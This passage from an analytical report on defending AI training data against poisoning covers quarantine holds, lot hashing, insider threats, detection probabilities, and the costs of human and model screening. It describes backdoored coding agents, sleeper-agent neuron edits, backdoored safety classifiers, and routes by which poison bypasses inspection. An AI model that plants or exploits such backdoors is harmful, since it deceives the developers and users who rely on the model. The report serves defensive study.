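These measures take time and money, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of them would slow developers' work enough to discourage adoption. They want the US government to help by having security companies try to poison frontier models as an exercise, and by setting up a centre where developers and security agencies can share warnings. The exercise could measure how often a real company's inspectors miss an attack. The centre could make hold periods more useful by spreading news of attacks sooner.

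### Routes around the inspected lot

A lot test protects a model only from poison in the lot being tested. Suppose a developer has a 95% chance of catching an attack in its web crawls and a 90% chance in contractors' deliveries, but an engineer can add a folder of examples to the training run without any check. An attacker who can reach that folder avoids every check, though the checks on the crawl still work against someone who can only post on the web.

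Companies can overlook a whole stream of data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for bioweapons content had not covered 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The classifiers were meant to prevent misuse, so the case is not evidence about poisoned data. But a quarantine could fail in the same way if nobody checked that every stream went through it.

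One remedy would be to have the training software reject any file whose hash is not on the list of released lots, much as a medicine factory must verify that its quality unit released each ingredient before using it. An engineer who urgently wanted to add a folder of examples would have to get it tested or ask for an exception, with a record kept of who granted it.

Data can also change for legitimate reasons after the test, as engineers remove duplicates, filter, mix sources, and convert text into tokens. After any of these steps, the files no longer match the hashes recorded at intake, so a mismatch could come from either normal processing or tampering. If the developer has logged each step, a second team can repeat the processing on the frozen lot and compare the results. This works only if the software produces identical output each time. A language model that rewrites web pages may not,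 so its output should count as a new lot with its own test.

A hash can't reveal tampering by someone who can alter both the data and the recorded hash, so the people who prepare the data should not also keep the record. Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders a moderately likely source of attacks and single out executives, who can often override security controls or explain away unusual access. Requiring two signatures offers little protection if one signatory can fire the other.

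Most fine-tuning data comes from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne think an attacker would usually need inside access. They also think, though they have not measured it, that companies probably vet this data less thoroughly than web data, because companies expect attacks from the web and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. Outsiders could instead tamper with the data through user feedback. A group of users could coax biased answers from a chatbot and give each one a thumbs-up. An inspector who read one such conversation would see a satisfied user, so the developer would have to look for patterns across accounts.

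Forethought also warns that someone with access to a half-trained model might be able to design harmless-looking data that pushes that model towards a hidden goal. It suggests that companies add data generated midway through training only if they have tracked and vetted its provenance. A fixed hold would be awkward for such data because the company may need it within days.

### Poisoned datasets and models from other suppliers

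Many companies fine-tune someone else's model on datasets from public sites. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can each lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. A company can quarantine and test a downloaded dataset like any other lot, and such datasets are often small enough to screen in full. A downloaded checkpoint is harder to check because the data used to train it may not be available.

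Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied this second case in *Kerkoporta*, where the attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process and publishes only the resulting model, so the victim has no poisoned documents to sample. They fine-tuned open-weight coding agents to issue a harmful command when a trigger appeared, and the attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. Some of the backdoored models scored higher on standard tests than the clean ones, which would have given a user comparing scores a reason to choose them. They note that no established procedure can certify that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

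An attacker may not need to tamper with training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the network's small computing units. Advanced AI agents could detect the edits as anomalies in the model's parameters. Ordinary testing is less promising because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. A developer that builds on an outside model, or uses one to write or inspect training data, therefore has to verify the model separately from the data.

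Developers should also hold and screen the data used to train their inspection filters, because a filter can itself be backdoored. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed a study of backdoors planted in a safety classifier through its fine-tuning data, and of when they escape testers who can only try inputs and observe the results. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend planting known bad samples, but this would not expose such a backdoor unless one of the samples happened to contain the trigger.

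## An estimate of detection power, cost and delay

Two hypothetical lots can show roughly what inspection would cost and how often it would work. One is a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and the other is a fine-tuning dataset of 100,000 examples. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a web dataset of 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion documents, or about 1,000 tokens per document. At that length, the pretraining corpus would have about 15 billion documents.

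Each lot contains 250 poisoned items. That many were enough in pretraining for the simple backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, though nobody has published a test on a frontier model. In fine-tuning, some attacks needed a few dozen examples and others about 1,000.

### Reading a random sample

For a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned items, the developer has to inspect

1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

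of the lot, whatever its size. This is about 179 million documents in the corpus and about 1,190 examples in the fine-tuning dataset.

Suppose people read the samples at a cost of €30 an hour. At one minute per document, the corpus sample takes 3 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,500 people, and costs €89 million. A minute is only long enough to skim 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. At five minutes per example, the fine-tuning sample takes 99 hours and costs about €3,000.

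Each sample would contain three poisoned items on average, but they would be much harder to find in the corpus sample, which is larger. If readers flag one harmless document in 10,000, they would raise about 18,000 false alarms in the corpus sample, or 6,000 for every poisoned document. Somebody would have to recheck every flagged document without dismissing the poisoned ones. In the fine-tuning sample, there would probably be no false alarms.

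The results change with the assumptions as follows. Each row changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Documents to read in the corpus | Hours | Examples to read in the fine-tuning dataset | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned items, 95% chance, perfect readers | 179 million | 3.0 million | 1,190 | 99 |
| 100 poisoned items | 443 million | 7.4 million | 2,950 | 246 |
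| 1,000 poisoned items | 45 million | 750,000 | 300 | 25 |
| Readers recognise 50% of poisoned items | 357 million | 6.0 million | 2,380 | 199 |
| Readers recognise 10% of poisoned items | 1.8 billion | 30 million | 11,900 | 993 |
| 50% chance of detection | 42 million | 690,000 | 277 | 23 |

Even with these changes, people could not practically read enough of the corpus to have a good chance of finding any of the 250. A team that read 10,000 documents would have about one chance in 6,000 of drawing at least one, and reading a million would raise the chance to only 1.7%. In the fine-tuning dataset, reading 1,000 examples would give a 92% chance.

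If an attack needed to poison 0.1% of the corpus instead of a fixed number of documents, a random sample of 3,000 documents would have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document, and people could read the sample in 50 hours.

A developer that only wants to deter a contractor's staff can read much less. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of detection was enough. With 250 poisoned examples and readers who recognize every one they read, the developer would need to read about 90 examples, which takes less than eight hours.

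Sampling the web crawl before the quality filters run would hardly help. If the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured for pages with comments applied to the whole crawl, 250 poisoned documents after filtering would correspond to about 4,500 before it, among some 208 billion documents. The developer would still have to read about 137 million documents.

### Shared weaknesses and scattered poison

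The table assumes that readers miss poisoned items independently. If they can recognise only half of all attack designs, the 1.2% sample has a 47.5% chance of detecting the attack in either lot. Reading every item would raise this only to 50%, and in the corpus it would take 250 million hours instead of 3 million.

The money would be better spent on a second team that uses a different kind of inspection. Suppose this team also recognises half of all designs, independently of the first, so that together they recognise three quarters. If both teams read the 1.2% sample, the chance of detection rises to 71%. For the fine-tuning dataset this takes about 200 hours, whereas one team would need 8,300 hours to read everything and would still have only a 50% chance.

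An attacker who used several designs would be easier to catch. With five designs of 50 documents each, and the same 50% chance that readers recognise each design, the 1.2% sample would detect the attack 72% of the time. A careful attacker would therefore use one well-tested design.

The poison may also arrive in several lots. The roughly 190,000 attempts needed to plant 250 web comments could easily take months, so the comments would end up in several monthly crawls. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a 15-trillion-token dataset made from 96 such crawls.

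Suppose the corpus consists of 100 lots with two or three poisoned documents in each. Reading 1.2% of every lot still gives a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document overall, but the chance in any single lot is only 3%. A developer that trained on each lot as soon as it passed would have an even chance of training on 23 lots before it first found a poisoned document. For a 95% chance in each lot, it would have to read about 70% of every lot. Testing the whole corpus before training on any of it avoids this problem.

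The difference is smaller for fine-tuning data. If the 100,000 examples arrive in ten deliveries with 25 poisoned examples each, reading 119 examples from each delivery gives a 26% chance of catching the attack in any given delivery. Raising this chance to 95% would require reading about 1,130 examples from each, which would take 940 hours in total.

### Screening every document with a small model

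A small model can read the whole corpus for a tiny fraction of the computation that training requires. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token. Training on the token takes about six, because the training software must also work out how to adjust each parameter. If the screening model has *p* parameters and the model in training has *P*, then

screening ÷ training ≈ 2p ÷ 6P = p ÷ 3P.

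Some large models use only part of their parameters for each token, and *P* counts only those active parameters. For a screening model with 1 billion parameters and a trained model with 100 billion active ones, the ratio is about 0.3%.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter for hazardous biology allows a rough check of the formula. Filtering added 0.83% to the computation for training, but running the classifier added only 0.25%. Most of the rest came from using Llama models to write and label the classifier's training examples, which a developer need not repeat for every lot. The classifier ran only on documents that contained two or more blocklisted terms, and the formula predicts about half the computation that the paper reports for them. Such documents are probably longer than average, which could explain the gap.

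The number of arithmetic operations is a poor guide to the cost of filtering, however. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run occupied 80 GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, for a day and a half. This is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the 15,632 GPU-hours they report for training. The blocklist ran on ordinary processors, so many of the GPUs may have been idle.

For a fairer comparison, suppose the developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on the example corpus. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured in their own training, this takes about 4.5 million GPU-hours. Scaling up the published screening runs to 15 trillion tokens gives these shares:

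| Source | What did the screening | Tokens screened | GPU-hours reported | GPU-hours for the corpus | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues | Small classifier for educational text | 15 trillion | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0.13% |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | Model with 0.5 billion parameters | 24 trillion | 90,000 | 56,000 | 1.3% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Blocklist, then a classifier | 550 billion | 2,880 | 79,000 | 1.8% |

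The shares are approximate because the types of GPU differ. Essential AI's model should have needed less than 0.2% according to the formula, so a developer should expect to use several times the theoretical minimum. Even so, screening everything takes about 2% of training compute or less. It is also quick, since Essential AI's run took about a week on 512 GPUs.

Screening takes a larger share of total compute when the trained model is small. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports that choosing the data for a model with under a billion parameters took 6,800 GPU-hours, about 15% of the total, while training took 38,600. Most of those hours went to estimating how much different data influenced the model's abilities, which takes more computation than reading each document once.

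### What full screening gains

A small model that checks every document but detects only 1.2% of the poisoned ones is as likely to find at least one as a perfect detector that checks only a 1.2% sample, provided the small model's misses are independent.

The drawback is more false alarms. Screening the corpus at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 produces 1.5 million of them, and at 1% it produces 150 million. A stronger model could recheck the flagged documents, which at the 1% rate would be slightly fewer than the 179 million in the random sample. If the small model flagged 30% of the poisoned documents, the stronger model would read 75 of them, compared with three in the random sample.

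This advantage depends on the small model flagging poisoned documents more often than clean ones. The filters tested on Poison Fountain's code barely did so. Phantom Transfer's uninformed judge flagged clean documents more often, so the documents it flagged would contain less poison than a random sample of the same size.

Full screening can also remove enough poison to stop an attack. A screen that removed 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, too few to create Souly and colleagues' backdoor. Reading a random sample and deleting only the poisoned documents in it would remove only about three. But an attacker who expected a 60% loss could plant 625 documents and still have 250 left.

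### The price of careful inspection

*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on training a language model, assumes a price of €2 per GPU-hour for the A100, an older chip. Newer chips usually cost more, so estimates at this price are probably low. At €2, training the example model costs about €9 million, and screening the whole corpus with the runs in the last table would cost between €12,000 and €160,000.

Larger models are better at judging difficult text but cost much more to run. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to use on their entire pretraining corpus. An inspector as large as the trained model would add a third to the computation just by reading the corpus, according to the formula above.

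*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) gives a practical rate for larger models. It used seven language models, one with 397 billion parameters, to analyse account transactions. They read 24.9 billion tokens and wrote 0.9 billion in about 2,840 GPU-hours, including reruns after crashes. At that rate, reading the example corpus would take 1.7 million GPU-hours and cost about €3.4 million.

That price covers only a brief verdict on each document. The models read 28 tokens for every token they wrote, so at the same rate an inspector could write only about 36 tokens about a 1,000-token document. Answers in the study averaged about 2,000 tokens. Reasoning at that length about every document in the corpus could cost as much as €190 million, about 20 times the cost of training. This estimate is on the high side because it treats all of the study's computing time as writing time.

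| Inspector | Documents read | Poisoned documents among them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one minute per document | 179 million | About 3 | €89 million |
| Larger models, about 2,000 tokens of reasoning | 179 million | About 3 | €2.3 million |
| Larger models, brief verdict | 15 billion | 250 | €3.4 million |
| Model with 0.5 billion parameters | 15 billion | 250 | €110,000 |
| Small classifier | 15 billion | 250 | €12,000 |

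The choice is easier for the fine-tuning dataset. If its 100,000 examples are also about 1,000 tokens long, a larger model could reason at length about all of them for about €1,300, which is less than people would charge to read 1.2% of them. A developer therefore has little reason to have a model read only a sample. Having people read every example would cost about €250,000, which may be worth paying for data that strongly affects a model's behaviour.

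### What is left for random sampling

Sampling still makes sense for inspection that takes too much labor or compute to apply to everything. Penedo and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to score 460,000 random web pages for educational value. They trained a small classifier on 410,000 of the scores, tested it on the other 50,000, and then ran it on all 15 trillion tokens. A developer could likewise have experts or a strong model label a sample for hazardous content, then train a small classifier on the labels to screen the whole corpus. If the corpus contained only 250 poisoned documents, though, a random sample of 460,000 would almost certainly include none, so the developer would have to create its own poisoned examples.

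Sampling can also measure what a screen misses, but the sample must come from the documents that passed. Chen and colleagues checked whether their filter's flags were correct by reading some of the flagged documents, and found that these did match the harmful information they wanted to remove.

Suppose inspectors read *n* random documents that passed the screen and find nothing wrong. If a share *p* of those documents were bad, a perfect inspector would find none with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit of about

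p = 3/n.

A clean sample of one million documents is therefore consistent with up to about 3 bad documents per million, or 45,000 in the corpus. If the inspectors recognise only half of the bad documents, the limit doubles to 90,000. These limits are 180 and 360 times the 250 documents that could plant a backdoor. To bring the limit down to 250, the developer would again have to read 179 million documents.

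An upper limit of 45,000 hazardous documents can be useful. Suppose one document in 10,000 was hazardous before screening, or 1.5 million in total. If a sample of one million documents taken after screening contained no hazardous ones, this would indicate that the screen had removed at least 97% of them. People could read the sample in about 17,000 hours for €500,000, and larger models could reason about every document in it for roughly €13,000. The developer could repeat the measurement whenever it changed the screen or added a source.

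Training trial models on a random sample of the corpus is not a reliable way to reveal a backdoor. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models with 1.7 billion parameters to compare ways of filtering data, many of them on about 28 billion tokens. A random sample of that size from the example corpus would contain an average of 0.5 poisoned documents. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on the whole corpus would take about 1% of the computation of the full training run, or roughly €90,000 at the same efficiency. This is affordable, but a model that small may not learn what the full model would.

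### Holding the corpus for a day, a month or three months

Storage is the cheapest part of a hold. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* gives the size of its 15-trillion-token dataset as 44 terabytes. At an assumed price of €20 per terabyte per month, storing it would cost €880 a month. Raw web pages take more space. The April 2024 crawl contained 386 tebibytes of uncompressed text and page code, which would cost about €8,500 a month to store. With a 90-day hold, a developer might have three such crawls waiting, at about €25,000 a month, though most developers would keep the data anyway.

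A hold also delays the use of new data. If a corpus draws on 96 crawls and a new one appears each month, a 30-day hold excludes the latest crawl and a 90-day hold excludes the latest three, or about 3% of the crawls. The model's knowledge would end one or three months earlier, which matters less if the model can search the web. The developer can use the excluded crawls for its next model.

Idle GPUs would cost much more than storage. If the GPUs for a 90-day training run sat unused during a 90-day hold, the computing bill would double, from €9 million to €18 million for the example model.

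| Hold | Storage for the filtered corpus | Monthly crawls left out | Idle GPUs before a 90-day run | Software attacks from the earlier table discovered in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | €30 | None in most months | €100,000 (1% of training) | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| 30 days | €880 | 1 | €3 million (33%) | 7 of 10 |
| 90 days | €2,640 | 3 | €9 million (100%) | 8 of 10 |

Extending the hold period from 30 days to 90 costs up to €6 million more in idle computing time and would have caught one more attack. The figures in the last column are probably too optimistic for a web crawl, because most pages have few readers.

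A developer can usually avoid the idle time by starting the run with data that has already completed its hold and adding newer lots as they are released. In a 90-day run, a lot that arrived on the first day and needed a 30-day hold could enter a third of the way through.

With this schedule, a backdoor might be stronger in the finished model, because poison in a lot that enters late would have less clean training after it. When Souly and colleagues kept training models on clean data after planting a backdoor, its success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The developer could reduce the risk by using the newest lots in the middle of the run and saving older, well-checked data for the end.

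### Six weeks in a race between companies

If a hold postpones training, the developer may worry more about its competitors than about idle GPUs. For a sense of scale, Anthropic recently delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the delay in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (its parameters), not to inspect training data.

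Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as adding that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By this standard, a 30-day hold that delayed a whole training run would be a serious setback, and a 90-day hold would be more than twice as long as Anthropic's minimum delay.

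A single wait may set work back by much less than its length. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would use the computing power for their later training. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a forecast from the AI Futures Project's model. It predicts that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The forecast doesn't contradict Amodei, who was describing a company's position in a race.

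Repeated waits cause more delay than a single wait. Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models. Lifland estimates that applying this rule throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With waits of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work.

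A 90-day hold on model-generated data could similarly delay every generation of models if each one writes training data for the next. A hold on web crawls delays only the first delivery.

### Data that cannot wait

Even a one-day hold is impractical for the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and each step uses attempts by the latest version of the model. Holding every batch for one day would stretch the run to at least 1,000 days, or almost three years. The developer's only option is to screen the attempts automatically as they appear.

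User feedback and late corrections are less time-sensitive. Even the data that OpenAI collected 28 days before releasing GPT-6 Astra could have waited a day. These late additions may be small enough for a larger model to read in full. At the rate above, reasoning at length about 10,000 1,000-token examples would take about 63 GPU-hours and cost around €130. Ten GPUs could finish in less than seven hours, within a one-day hold.
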